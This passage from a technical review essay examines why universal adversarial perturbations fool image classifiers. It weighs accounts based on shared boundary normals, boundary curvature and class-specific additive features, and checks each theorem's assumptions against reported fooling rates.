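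The proof also uses a random vector from the subspace, and the best vector there can be much shorter. If the normals point along 1,000 perpendicular directions, adding together the smallest perturbation along each gives a vector about 1,600 long, an eighth of the theorem's bound. So even a 1,000-dimensional subspace would not rule out flat boundaries.

A more serious limitation is that a subspace containing v also contains −v, so the normals can lie in it and still point away from v. For one fixed v to fool 85% of images by crossing the nearest flat boundary, v·n(x) must be positive for all of those images, so most of the normals must lie in the same half of the subspace. The singular values of N cannot show whether they do, because reversing the sign of any column of N does not change them.

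### Shared directions inside the network

The singular values show that the normals share directions, but not where those directions come from. A method in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) suggests a source. It looks for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, without using the decision boundary.

Let f(x) be the output of the layer and J(x) its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value. For a small v,

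f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the v that makes this change large for a whole batch of images at once:

max Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_∞ = 10

This amounts to stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix and finding its leading singular vector, generalised to norms other than ℓ2. The exponent q controls how much weight the largest changes receive. The method starts from some v and repeats four operations: multiply by the stacked matrix, raise the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1 while keeping the entry's sign, multiply by the transposed matrix, and replace each entry by its sign. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, but standard software for training networks can do both multiplications without building it. The final pattern raises or lowers every pixel value by exactly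 10.

With 64 photographs and q = 10, the best pattern fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With q near 5, the rate on VGG-19 rose to about 63%. Using 16 photographs still gave a rate of 56%. In the same comparison, the 2016 algorithm reached about 20% with 128 photographs.

This method is closely related to the account based on normals. By the chain rule, the normal near an image is proportional to J(x)ᵀh(x), with the derivatives taken at the boundary point. The vector h(x) is the direction inside the layer that most raises the new class's logit relative to the old one's. Even if h(x) varies a lot between images, multiplying by J(x)ᵀ gives more weight to the input directions to which the layer is most sensitive. If those directions are the same for all images, the normals will lean towards them.

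One would expect this in early layers. The first convolutional layer applies the same filters to every photograph, so its Jacobian before any non-linear step is the same for all of them. In the layers just after it, the Jacobian differs between images mainly because different units are active. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that layers near the input tended to give stronger perturbations. VGG-19's pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more often than those networks' own patterns did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of every design learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of edges disturbs them all.

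Disturbing a layer more still doesn't necessarily push more images across a boundary. One of VGG-19's later layers had a singular value almost four times that of the best layer, but its pattern fooled only 52% of images. Some of the disturbance must be in directions that have no effect on later layers.

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular VectorsAttack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) presents a version that changes only 5% of the pixels. After each round, it keeps the largest entries of v and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as the rounds progress. The table gives fooling rates from 256 photographs. The original, dense method could change each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, while the sparse one could use the full range.

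| Network | Dense, every pixel | Sparse, 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 50.1% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 94.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 34.3% | 89.1% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 31.1% | 43.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 13.5% | 15.2% |

The dense column is the better test of shared sensitive directions because the sparse patterns are much larger. Changing 2,509 pixel values by 255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12,800, compared with 3,900 for the dense pattern, and a derivative doesn't reliably predict the effect of a step that large. The dense column shows a moderate effect on most networks, including transformers, and a weak one on EfficientNet-B3. On ResNet-152, Kuvshinova and colleagues could match the dense method's fooling rate with a sparse pattern that changed 0.27% of the pixels. The two patterns then have similar ℓ2 norms, so most of the sparse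 method's advantage probably comes from using larger perturbations.

### The leading direction of the gradients

Other methods use the gradients of the loss, which are easier to compute than the normals. *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) shows how the best direction depends on whether the perturbation must have the same sign for every image. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at image xᵢ, and let ḡ be the mean of these gradients. Adding the same small v to every image raises the average loss by about v·ḡ, so the best v points along ḡ.

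Now let each image have its own multiple τᵢ of a shared unit vector v, with a penalty (λ/2)τᵢ² on its size. The best τᵢ for an image is (v·gᵢ)/λ, which gives a gain of (v·gᵢ)²/(2λ). The average gain over K images is

(1/2λ) vᵀCv, where C = (1/K) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The best v is the leading eigenvector of C, the gradients' second-moment matrix. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel in the mean ḡ but reinforce each other in C. The mean therefore corresponds to a universal perturbation, and the eigenvector to a universal direction.

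Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, applied the eigenvector method outside image recognition, to channel decoders, which try to recover a transmitted block of bits from a noisy signal. They added the same vector, with a norm of at most a thousandth of the signal's, to every received signal. For one transformer decoder and one type of code, at the lowest noise level tested, the decoder failed on one block in 1,400 without an added vector. Random noise of the same size raised this to one in 610, a universal perturbation found by gradient ascent to one in 98, and the leading eigenvector to one in 58. The eigenvector did more damage than gradient ascent in all 24 combinations of decoder, code and noise level.

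The gradients of these decoders clearly share a direction. But the vector causes a failure in only one block in 58, so it makes a rare error more common and does not fool the decoder on most inputs. An attack computed separately for each signal caused a failure about one time in eight.

The evidence for a single leading direction on images is contradictory. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, scale each image's attack direction to length 1 before taking the leading singular vector. When the directions come from DeepFool, this is essentially the first singular vector of the 2016 matrix N. They prove that the vector, made long enough, keeps much of the per-image attack's fooling rate if λ, the average squared cosine between the vector and the attack directions, is close to 1. As before, the vector's sign may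 depend on the image. The guarantee never exceeds λ, so it is useful only if the directions are nearly parallel.

A second theorem shows that the number of images needed to find the vector grows in proportion to 1/λ but only with the logarithm of the number of pixel values, provided that the first eigenvalue is well above the second. This would explain why universal attacks need only a small base set of images.

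The vector, computed from 64 images and scaled to 4% of the average image norm (the same proportion as the 2016 ℓ2 budget), fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on only 9% to 13% of images. Random noise of the same relative size had fooled CaffeNet about as often. Using 1,024 images instead of 64 made little difference. The random vector from CaffeNet's top 100 directions had fooled 38%. The networks differ, but this suggests that the normals share many weak directions instead of one strong one.

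Choi and Farnia report much higher fooling rates. With a budget of 10% of the average image norm, their leading eigenvector fooled six ImageNet networks on 90.0% to 96.7% of images when each image had its own multiple of the vector, and on 87.2% to 93.6% when all images had the same multiple. The fixed version reached 92.2% on VGG-19, whereas Kamath and colleagues measured 32% on VGG-19 with a slightly larger budget. Choi and Farnia do not scale the gradients to equal length, and they use many more images, but it is unclear whether either difference can explain a gap of 60 points.

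If the higher figures are right, they are hard to reconcile with one flat boundary near each image. An eigenvector has no natural sign, since v and −v fit the gradients equally well. When an image has only one flat boundary within reach, at most one of the two can cross it, so the fooling rates of v and −v total at most 100%. If every image were like this, Choi and Farnia would have needed to choose the better sign each time, or have a good deal of luck, for their fixed vector to exceed 87% on all six networks. Otherwise, both v and −v must cross a boundary for many images. This could happen because a different class lies on each side, or because the boundary bends around the image.

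## Does the curvature of the decision boundary explain it?

In a 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained universal perturbations mainly by the curvature of the decision boundary around images. They argued that deep networks have certain directions along which the boundary curves towards nearly every image, and that a universal perturbation is a step in one of those directions. On this account, the perturbation need not line up with the boundary normals, because a sideways step can also reach the curved boundary.

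### Slices and signs

A boundary in 150,528 dimensions is easier to picture through a flat slice. For an image x, the smallest perturbation r(x) that reaches the boundary ends at the point z = x + r(x). The plane through x that contains r(x) and some other direction v cuts the boundary along a curve, called a normal section because the plane contains the boundary normal at z. The curvature of the section at z is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a straight line has zero curvature and a tight bend has a large curvature.

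The curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, with the centre of the fitted circle on the image's side. It is negative where the boundary bends away, so that moving sideways from the image increases the distance to the boundary.

Each direction v gives its own section, and a boundary can be curved in one section and flat in another. The first principal direction is the sideways direction with the largest curvature. Each later one is the most curved direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The curvatures along these directions are the principal curvatures.

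To compute them, let F be the logit of the new class minus the logit of the old one, and let H be its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at z. For a direction v that runs along the boundary, the curvature is

vᵀHv / (‖v‖₂² ‖∇F(z)‖₂)

Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes H ten times larger but doesn't move the decision boundary. The gradient also becomes ten times longer, so dividing by its length cancels the factor of ten.

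### How far sideways is the boundary?

Work within one slice and measure all lengths in units of the image's distance to the boundary, so that ‖r‖₂ = 1. Write u for a step that starts at the boundary point z. Suppose that the region with the image's own label lies inside the circle

κ‖u‖₂² + r·u = 0

where a larger κ means a tighter bend. Now move from the image by a vector v of length ρ, perpendicular to r. Seen from z, the end point is u = v − r, so ‖u‖₂² = ρ² + 1 and r·u = −1. The end point is on or outside the circle, and therefore has a different label, once

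κρ² + κ − 1 ≥ 0

For κ = 0.04 this gives ρ = √(0.96/0.04) ≈ 4.9, so the image can leave its region by moving sideways about five times its distance to the nearest boundary point. For a flat boundary, κ is zero and the condition becomes −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no sideways step can take the image out of its region.

Pythagoras' theorem gives the same answer. For κ = 0.04, the circle has radius 12.5 and the image is 11.5 from its centre, so the sideways distance is √(12.5² − 11.5²) ≈ 4.9. The radius is 1/(2κ), so κ is half the curvature defined above. The caption in the 2017 analysis gives the radius as 1/κ, which does not match the formula. The factor of two does not affect the argument, but it matters when inserting measured curvatures into the formula.

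The sign of v makes no difference because ρ is squared. When κ is small, the distance is about 1/√κ, so quadrupling κ halves the distance. κ cannot exceed ½. At that value the circle has radius 1 and is centred on the image, and a smaller circle would bring the boundary closer than the assumed distance of 1.

### The curved-boundary theorem

For a universal perturbation, the same sideways step has to work for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume a subspace S with m dimensions in which, for almost every image, a share of at least 1 − β of the directions have a bend of at least κ. They prove that there is then a single vector v with

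‖v‖₂ ≤ √(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of a share of at least 1 − δ − β of the images. The text numbers this theorem 2 where it first appears and 4 elsewhere. Unlike the flat-boundary theorem, it concerns a true universal perturbation, with the same sign for every image.

The proof again picks v at random, this time from the vectors of length ρ in S. Such a vector is rarely exactly perpendicular to r, which adds a term to the condition:

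κρ² + κ − 1 + (1 − 2κ) v·r ≥ 0

The bend contributes κρ² whatever the sign of v. The product v·r measures how far v leans towards the nearest boundary point, and for half of all draws it is negative, so v leans away. But in m dimensions a random vector rarely leans far in any given direction, and the probability that v·r falls below −ρ√(2 log(2/δ)/m) is at most δ. We can therefore choose ρ so that κρ² exceeds the distance of 1 plus ρ√(2 log(2/δ)/m). Solving for ρ gives the bound, in which 1/√κ is the length at which the bend alone covers the distance of 1, and the other term is the extra length needed in case v leans away. As in the flat case, averaging over images then shows that some v does at least as well as a random one does on average.

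With κ = 0.04, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 5.4 + 5 = 10.4 times the distance to the boundary. For the same m and δ, the flat-boundary theorem gives a bound of 82 times that distance.

The theorem places no condition on the normals, but its other assumptions are strong. All images must be at the same distance from the boundary, though this is only for convenience. The circle must contain the image's region all the way out to distance ρ, whereas ordinary curvature describes the boundary only at z. A boundary that starts to bend and then straightens out would have positive curvature at z and still fail this condition. (The printed definition of the condition has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses the right one.)

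The required bend also has to hold for every step u in the plane of r(x) and v, including steps along r(x). In that direction, H describes how quickly the gap between the two logits grows beyond the boundary, which the principal curvatures don't measure. Finally, the same subspace S has to work for almost all images. The theorem assumes this shared subspace, which makes the perturbation universal, but doesn't explain why a trained network would have one.

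### The subspace on real networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the subspace in a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point, computed the Hessian there and projected it onto the directions that run along the boundary. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Positive and negative curvatures cancel in this average, so a direction ranks high only if the boundary curves along it towards many of the images.

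The directions carried over to new images. Across 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in the subspace was clearly positive when m was small. The group then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool most images. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same norm from the subspace of normals fooled at most 65%, according to *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019), the doctoral thesis that gives the fullest account of this work.

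On CaffeNet the matrices were so large that he kept only the most curved direction, computed from 200 images. With an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, it fooled 67.2% of validation images, compared with 85.4% for the 2016 algorithm. He suspects that the small number of images accounts for part of the gap. He also compares the 67.2% with the 38% for the normals, but this comparison is uneven because the 67.2% is for the top curved direction, while the 38% is for a random vector from 100 dimensions of the normals. CaffeNet labels all the perturbed photographs that the thesis shows for the curved direction "bubble", and the theorem does not explain why they should end up in the same class.

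The group also drew normal sections for CaffeNet and LeNet, using the universal perturbation from the 2016 algorithm as v. The boundary curved strongly towards the image in these sections and was nearly flat in sections along random directions. The thesis adds similar pictures for ResNet-18 and ResNet-152. The 2016 algorithm does not use curvature, yet its perturbations lie along curved directions.

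Some of this was bound to happen, though, because the algorithm chose v for fooling images. If v is almost perpendicular to r(x) and adding it still moves the image across the boundary, the boundary must somehow approach from the side. Showing only a few pictures also leaves a lot of room to choose which planes to show, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show sections of one network that range from highly curved to flat, depending on the plane.

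The curved directions overlap between networks. The group compared the subspaces of LeNet and NiN, another network trained on CIFAR-10, by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to those already used. The first few angles were very small, far smaller than for two random subspaces. On ImageNet, a direction computed on CaffeNet mostly gave positively curved sections on VGG-16 too. This overlap would explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

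A shared subspace also explains why a single network has many universal perturbations. Two random vectors in a subspace of a few hundred dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.05. They are nearly perpendicular, though much less so than random vectors in the whole image space, and both are mixtures of the same few hundred patterns. The five GoogLeNet perturbations of 2016 likewise had small cosines with one another and looked similar.

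### Has anyone measured κ?

The theorem predicts a length, which could be checked on LeNet against the length that works. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so random noise needs a norm of roughly √3,072 ≈ 55 times the distance to the boundary. A fifth of that is 11, and with m = 100 the theorem guarantees a fooling rate of 85% at that length if κ is about 0.04.

The average curvatures that the group reports for LeNet are roughly between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴, depending on m. They cannot be compared with 0.04, because the formula for them leaves out the division by the gradient's length. Since κ is half the ordinary curvature, the conversion is

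κ = ½ × (reported average) × ‖r(x)‖₂/‖∇F(z)‖₂

To reach 0.04, the ratio on the right would have to be between about 110 and 800. The group reports neither length. An average would not be enough anyway, because the theorem requires a minimum curvature along most directions.

A later chapter of the thesis comes closer to checking the predicted length, because it does divide by the gradient's length. Its averaged principal curvatures for LeNet and NiN lie roughly between −0.04 and 0.02. But these belong to each image's own principal directions, which may differ from image to image, and the distances needed for the conversion are again missing, so the predicted length remains unchecked.

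The missing value of κ would show how much the boundary's curvature contributes to the fooling. For a perturbation v of length ρ = 11, curvature contributes κρ² = 121κ towards the distance of 1 needed to cross the boundary. If κ is 0.04, that contribution is almost 5, and curvature is plainly the main cause. If κ is below 0.008, curvature alone cannot carry an image across, so v must also have a component pointing towards the boundary. For a random vector of this length from a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the normals, the component along a normal is typically about 1.1, towards the boundary or away from it, so the vector would sometimes cross even a flat boundary.

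The curved subspace probably contains a large part of the normals. In the later chapter, Moosavi Dezfooli built a similar subspace of 200 shared curved directions, ignoring the sign of the curvature. Per-image perturbations had 64% of their length inside it on LeNet and 60% on NiN, compared with 25% for a random vector. The experiment comparing curved directions with normals therefore used two overlapping subspaces. It shows that the curved one is better for choosing perturbations, but it doesn't isolate curvature as the reason.

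### Curvature over a distance

Most of these networks use ReLUs, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its decision boundary consists of flat facets that meet at creases. As Jetley, Lord and Torr point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), the curvature is zero on every facet and undefined at every crease. Taken literally, a theorem about positive curvature would never apply to such a boundary.

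In practice, researchers compute the Hessian from the change in the gradient over a small but finite step h:

Hz ≈ (∇F(x + hz) − ∇F(x))/h

This treats the facets as a smooth surface, just as a geodesic dome looks round from a distance. The result depends on h. Moosavi Dezfooli regards this as an advantage, and I think most readers would agree, because attacks also cover a finite distance and variations on a tiny scale are irrelevant to them.

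However, the theorem depends on the full length of v, about 11 distances on LeNet and about 40 on CaffeNet. A Hessian computed with a much smaller h does not show that the bend continues that far. Jetley and colleagues likewise say that the second-order approximation must hold over a wide enough range and for enough images. The success of the random vectors is indirect evidence that it holds on LeNet.

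### One bent boundary or several flat ones

An image changes its label when v moves it across the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Curvature matters only because it shortens the distance to the boundary along v, and other factors can shorten it too. A linear classifier with many classes has universal perturbations even though all its boundaries are flat. Positive curvature in shared directions is therefore sufficient for universal perturbations but not necessary. The 2017 analysis calls curvature "the governing factor", which is a stronger claim than its theorem supports.

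The 85% on LeNet does rule out the simplest alternative, that each image has only one flat boundary within reach. In that case, random vectors from a subspace would fool at most half of the images on average, because a draw is as likely to produce −v as v. Even the 65% from the subspace of normals is above that limit, though it is the best result and may be partly due to luck.

Several flat boundaries could still produce 85%. In a linear classifier with ten classes, v might push nearly every image into one class and −v into another. A single boundary that bends around the image leads to the same class on both sides, so one can test the two explanations by comparing the classes that v and −v produce.

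Jetley and colleagues repeated the Hessian analysis for each class separately on networks for small images. When they moved images far enough along a class's most positively curved direction, with either sign, that class's score overtook all the others. For example, both adding and subtracting one faint striped pattern made NiN classify CIFAR-10 images as "frog". This is hard to explain with flat boundaries, at least for these directions. A simple test would be to compare the dominant labels of v and −v for ordinary universal perturbations too.

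They also suggest a reason for the symmetry. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector has to respond to both a pattern and its negative. If the score for "bird" rises whenever a pattern is strongly present with either sign, then the boundary curves toward the image on both sides along that pattern. This is the closest thing in this literature to an explanation of the positive curvature. It also weakens the claim that curvature is the basic quantity, as does the fact that methods using only gradients find much the same directions.

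### Boundaries that look flat

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the decision boundaries are largely linear. They studied a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. To find points on the boundary between two digits, they moved along the line from a digit to a targeted adversarial version of it until the two classes had equal scores. They then fitted a hyperplane to the points for each pair of classes. In 38 of 81 cases, the predicted R², which measures how well the fit accounts for points left out of it, was at least 0.9.

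That is a generous reading of 38 out of 81. MNIST is also poorly suited to finding the kind of curvature that Jetley and colleagues describe, because its digits always have the same contrast and a network never has to recognise a negative image. All the boundary points came from one type of attack, so the fit covers only the parts of the boundary that this attack reaches.

Gupta and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from ImageNet networks. They removed the ReLUs from a trained network and replaced each max operation with an average, which leaves a purely linear classifier. From its weights they computed one perturbation per class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. These fooled 34% to 52% of images on five networks, while random perturbations fooled 8% to 10%. They are not universal perturbations, because the attacker has to know each image's class, but they show that a calculation without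 curvature can find directions that work for a large share of a class. Perturbations based on linearising VGG-16 afresh around each image fooled 96% or more, compared with 46% for the fixed linear version, so the success rate depends a good deal on how the network departs from a single linear function.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the fit on an adversarially trained network, and none of the 81 cases reached 0.9. This result and other measurements, in which adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, can both hold because the methods measure different things. Curvature at a point tests whether the boundary is flat near one image, while a hyperplane fitted to points near many images tests whether the whole boundary is one flat sheet. If the boundary is flat near every image but oriented differently near each one, a single hyperplane fits badly.

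Their other results suggest that this is what happened. Random vectors from the five leading directions of the per-image attacks fooled 36% of images in the ordinary network and 1.7% in the adversarially trained one. Either the loss of shared normals or the loss of curvature could explain that fall, and training on perturbed images changes both at once. Penalizing curvature alone would be a cleaner test, and Moosavi Dezfooli found that such a penalty makes networks more robust to per-image attacks.

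### Newer and larger networks

Measurements of boundary curvature in ImageNet networks are still indirect. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) notes that the decision boundary has no simple expression, and estimates its curvature from the classifier's responses to queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) measures curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian during an attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. But the loss can be curved where the boundary is flat. For example, the Hessian of the loss log(1 + e^(−w·x)) is nonzero even though the boundary w·x = 0 is a hyperplane.

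The most careful measurements so far come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with smooth units instead of ReLUs, so that the curvature is defined at every point and can be computed without a step h. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They computed the curvature at boundary points found this way for 50 images. A smaller check on the much bigger WideResNet-70-16 gave similar results.

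Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the ordinarily trained network, their average tended to be negative, even within the subspace of attack directions, where the curvatures were more extreme than in random subspaces. Moosavi Dezfooli had found the same bias in LeNet and NiN, where most principal curvatures were close to zero and the rest tended to be negative. The curved-boundary theorem is consistent with this bias because it requires positive curvature only within S. But positively curved directions are then a small minority, and saying only that the boundary is curved is too vague to explain why a single perturbation fools most inputs.

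Paiton and colleagues also criticise the curvature formulas in earlier work, which they tested on spheres, where the correct curvatures are known. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, all nine principal curvatures are 1. They report an average error of 0.1 for a formula that projects the Hessian with a properly normalised gradient. This part of the criticism is weaker than it looks, because the formula returns the nine correct values and the error comes entirely from an extra zero for the direction of the normal. The version printed in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis omits the normalisation in the projection and fails badly on the same test. If he used it as printed, his curvature values are unreliable, but the fooling rates of the resulting perturbations are still valid.

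Their distances are more informative about universal perturbations than their curvatures. For every CIFAR-10 test image, the search found more than 50 perpendicular directions that lead across the boundary, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly from one to the next. Flat boundaries could not produce this pattern, because with ten classes an image's region borders on at most nine others. If all nine boundaries were flat, each step of an exact search would use up one of their normals, and after nine steps every remaining direction would run parallel to all of them. An imperfect search might find a few more, but only much further away. So the boundary near these images bends over these distances, even though its average curvature at the measured points is negative.

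The 50 directions are specific to each image, and Paiton and colleagues did not look for directions common to many images. The direct evidence that the decision boundary bends in the same directions for different images still comes mainly from LeNet and NiN, together with one direction on CaffeNet and pictures of cross-sections of the boundary for larger networks.

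## Are the vulnerable directions the ones the network classifies with?

Jetley and colleagues interpret the shared curved directions as features. In their view, a network recognises a class largely by how strongly an image contains certain fixed patterns, and those patterns are the directions along which the class's boundary curves most. Adding one of these patterns to a photograph gives the network the same evidence as a real member of the class would. Universal perturbations would then be a by-product of how the network classifies ordinary images, and removing the vulnerability would reduce accuracy.

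### A set of directions for each class

The 2017 analysis averaged the Hessian over boundary points whatever the classes on either side. Jetley and colleagues computed a separate average for each class c:

1. Take an image that the network assigns to some other class ĉ.
2. Use DeepFool to move it to the boundary between ĉ and c.
3. Compute the Hessian of z_c − z_ĉ at that point.
4. Repeat for all images outside c, average the matrices and find the eigenvectors of the average.

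If an eigenvector has a large positive eigenvalue, the boundary on average curves along it towards images outside c. A long enough step along it, with either sign, should therefore carry those images into c. A large negative eigenvalue implies the reverse, that steps in either direction carry images out of c. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero should hardly matter. (Jetley and colleagues left out the projection onto the boundary, so their eigenvalues are only approximately curvatures.)

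Jetley and colleagues tested these predictions by moving images along an eigenvector and plotting the class scores. All the predictions held on networks for small images. Moving images along positively curved directions changed their classification to c, as with the "frog" pattern. Members of c left the class when moved along a negatively curved direction, and the scores barely changed over a wide range along flat directions. The researchers fixed c before computing each direction, so they could not match directions to classes after seeing the results. They saw no clear semantic link between the patterns, such as faint diamond-shaped stripes, and their classes.

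The curves for individual images are more informative than the averages. For a given direction, the score of class c traces nearly the same curve for every image, shifted up or down. The curve is roughly symmetric about some point and usually rises or falls steadily with distance from that point. The vertical shift depends on the rest of the image, so the direction's contribution adds to that of the rest of the image.

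### Why an additive score makes a perturbation universal

Let d be a direction of length 1, t = d·x the image's component along it, and x⊥ the rest of the image. The additive form is

z_c(x) ≈ G(t) + H(x⊥)

Suppose the scores of the other classes have this form too. Then so does the gap between c and any other class k:

z_c(x) − z_k(x) ≈ G_ck(t) + H_ck(x⊥)

Adding v = s·d replaces t with t + s and leaves x⊥ alone. The network therefore assigns the perturbed image to c if, for every other class k,

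G_ck(t + s) > −H_ck(x⊥)

The right-hand side is the deficit that class c has to make up. It varies from image to image but does not depend on v. If s is large enough for the left-hand side to exceed this deficit for 90% of images, adding v makes the network classify those images as c, so v is a universal perturbation targeting one class.

If G is symmetric with its minimum at zero, an image whose own component t equals −s ends up at the minimum, where the evidence for c is weakest. So s also has to be large compared with the spread of t across images.

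A linear classifier satisfies the additive form exactly, with a straight line for G. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2018) observed that a linear classifier's adversarial directions are also the ones that separate the classes. The deep networks differ because their G is symmetric, so both v and −v can add evidence for c.

The procedure favours directions that behave like this, because opposite curvatures cancel in the average Hessian. The similar curves therefore show that the score is additive in some directions, but not that it is additive in most. However, the Hessians describe curvature only near the boundary points, so averaging them does not force the curves to keep the same shape over long distances.

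Jetley and colleagues also say that their results explain the dominant labels reported in 2016. If each direction favours one class, an untargeted perturbation built from a few such directions will send many images to the same few classes. This is a good explanation of why dominant labels exist, but it is less clear why particular classes dominate, since the procedure finds directions for every class. Presumably the dominant classes are those whose G grows fastest within the budget, which one could check from the curves.

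### Keeping some directions and discarding the rest

If the network classifies with its curved directions, it should still classify images well when only their components along those directions are kept. Jetley and colleagues collected a fixed number of directions per class, made them perpendicular to one another and projected every image onto the subspace they span. They compared the most positively curved directions, the most negatively curved ones, both together and the flattest ones.

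Relatively few curved directions were often enough to recover most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat ones recovered far less. The sign of the curvature made little difference. Training and test accuracy were almost identical over the most curved directions and diverged only over the less important ones. This is further evidence against Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes the strongest adversarial examples, because the most vulnerable directions also generalise best.

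The group then projected three kinds of attack onto the same subspaces (DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal perturbations of 2016) and measured how much of their length remained. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of the perturbations' length. A third test had DeepFool search for the shortest perturbation within one subspace at a time. It needed only small perturbations in the subspaces useful for classification and much larger ones elsewhere.

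A simpler explanation for these results may be that natural images vary mostly along a small number of directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate that 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions. Any subspace that contains those components will preserve most of the image content, and so most of the accuracy, whether or not the network is especially sensitive there. Similarly, Jetley and colleagues found that DeepFool needed the smallest perturbations in the subspaces that held the most image content, and that people could recognise the objects in images projected onto those same subspaces.

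Comparing the most sensitive directions with an equal number of principal components would separate the effect of sensitivity from that of image content. Cui, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019), using VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They cut the network at a hidden layer, kept only the directions in which the loss changed most steeply, and fitted a simple polynomial to produce the class scores. This preserved more accuracy than keeping the same number of principal components of the layer's activity. At one layer with 16,384 units, 50 steep directions were enough to stay within 0.63 percentage points of the full network's 93.28% accuracy, before any retraining. On ResNet-110, accuracy fell by more than 3 points even after retraining. Overall, the results support the claim that networks classify with the directions to which they are most sensitive,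 although the directions tested were in a hidden layer rather than in the image.

### Lowering the resolution

Some proposed defences compress the image before classification to try to remove the adversarial perturbation. Jetley and colleagues argued that this cannot work well if the network needs the directions of the perturbation to classify. They reduced 2,000 ImageNet test images to a lower resolution, enlarged them back to 227 × 227 pixels and gave them to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They did the same with images carrying DeepFool perturbations, computed separately for each image on the original network, and then repeated the test with the perturbations multiplied by up to 10. The table gives the accuracy on clean images and the fooling rates.

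| Reduced to (pixels per side) | Clean accuracy | Original size | × 2 | × 5 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 120 | 51.8% | 36.2% | 49.8% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

DeepFool stops as soon as an image has crossed the boundary, so almost any disturbance can bring the image back. This can explain why a slight reduction seems to stop two thirds of the attacks while lowering accuracy by 2 points. At 200 pixels, the perturbation kept 83% of its length, and doubling the perturbation restored most of the fooling rate. Even the enlarged perturbations in the bottom right corner of the table are only about 1.5% of the length of an image.

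The fooling rates in the first column rise as the resolution falls, even though the perturbations get weaker. Some of those label changes probably come from the loss of detail, which also lowers clean accuracy.

The experiment shows that this defence gives much less protection than it first appears to. It is weaker evidence about universal perturbations, because it used a separate attack for each image.

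### Is curvature needed to find them?

Jetley and colleagues noticed that attacks using only gradients exploited the directions they had identified using Hessians. So they tried to find the directions without computing curvature. They stacked the DeepFool perturbations for many images into a matrix, as in the 2016 analysis of normals, and projected the images onto its leading singular vectors. The accuracy results were much the same. This method also required little enough computation to use on ImageNet networks, once they had reduced the perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels per side.

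A simple additive score shows why slopes can reveal a curved direction. Let G(t) = ½at², and suppose that t has mean zero and variance σ² across images. The slope at an image is at, which is positive for some images and negative for others, so

mean slope = 0, but mean squared slope = a²σ²

Singular vectors depend on squared components, so the opposite signs do not cancel. A direction ranks high if the score curves strongly along it and images vary along it. But a direction along which the score is a straight line, G(t) = bt, can also rank high, because its mean squared slope is b² even though it has no curvature. The Hessian picks up only the curved directions.

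The projection experiments therefore cannot show that curvature makes a direction useful or vulnerable. Sensitivity explains them equally well.

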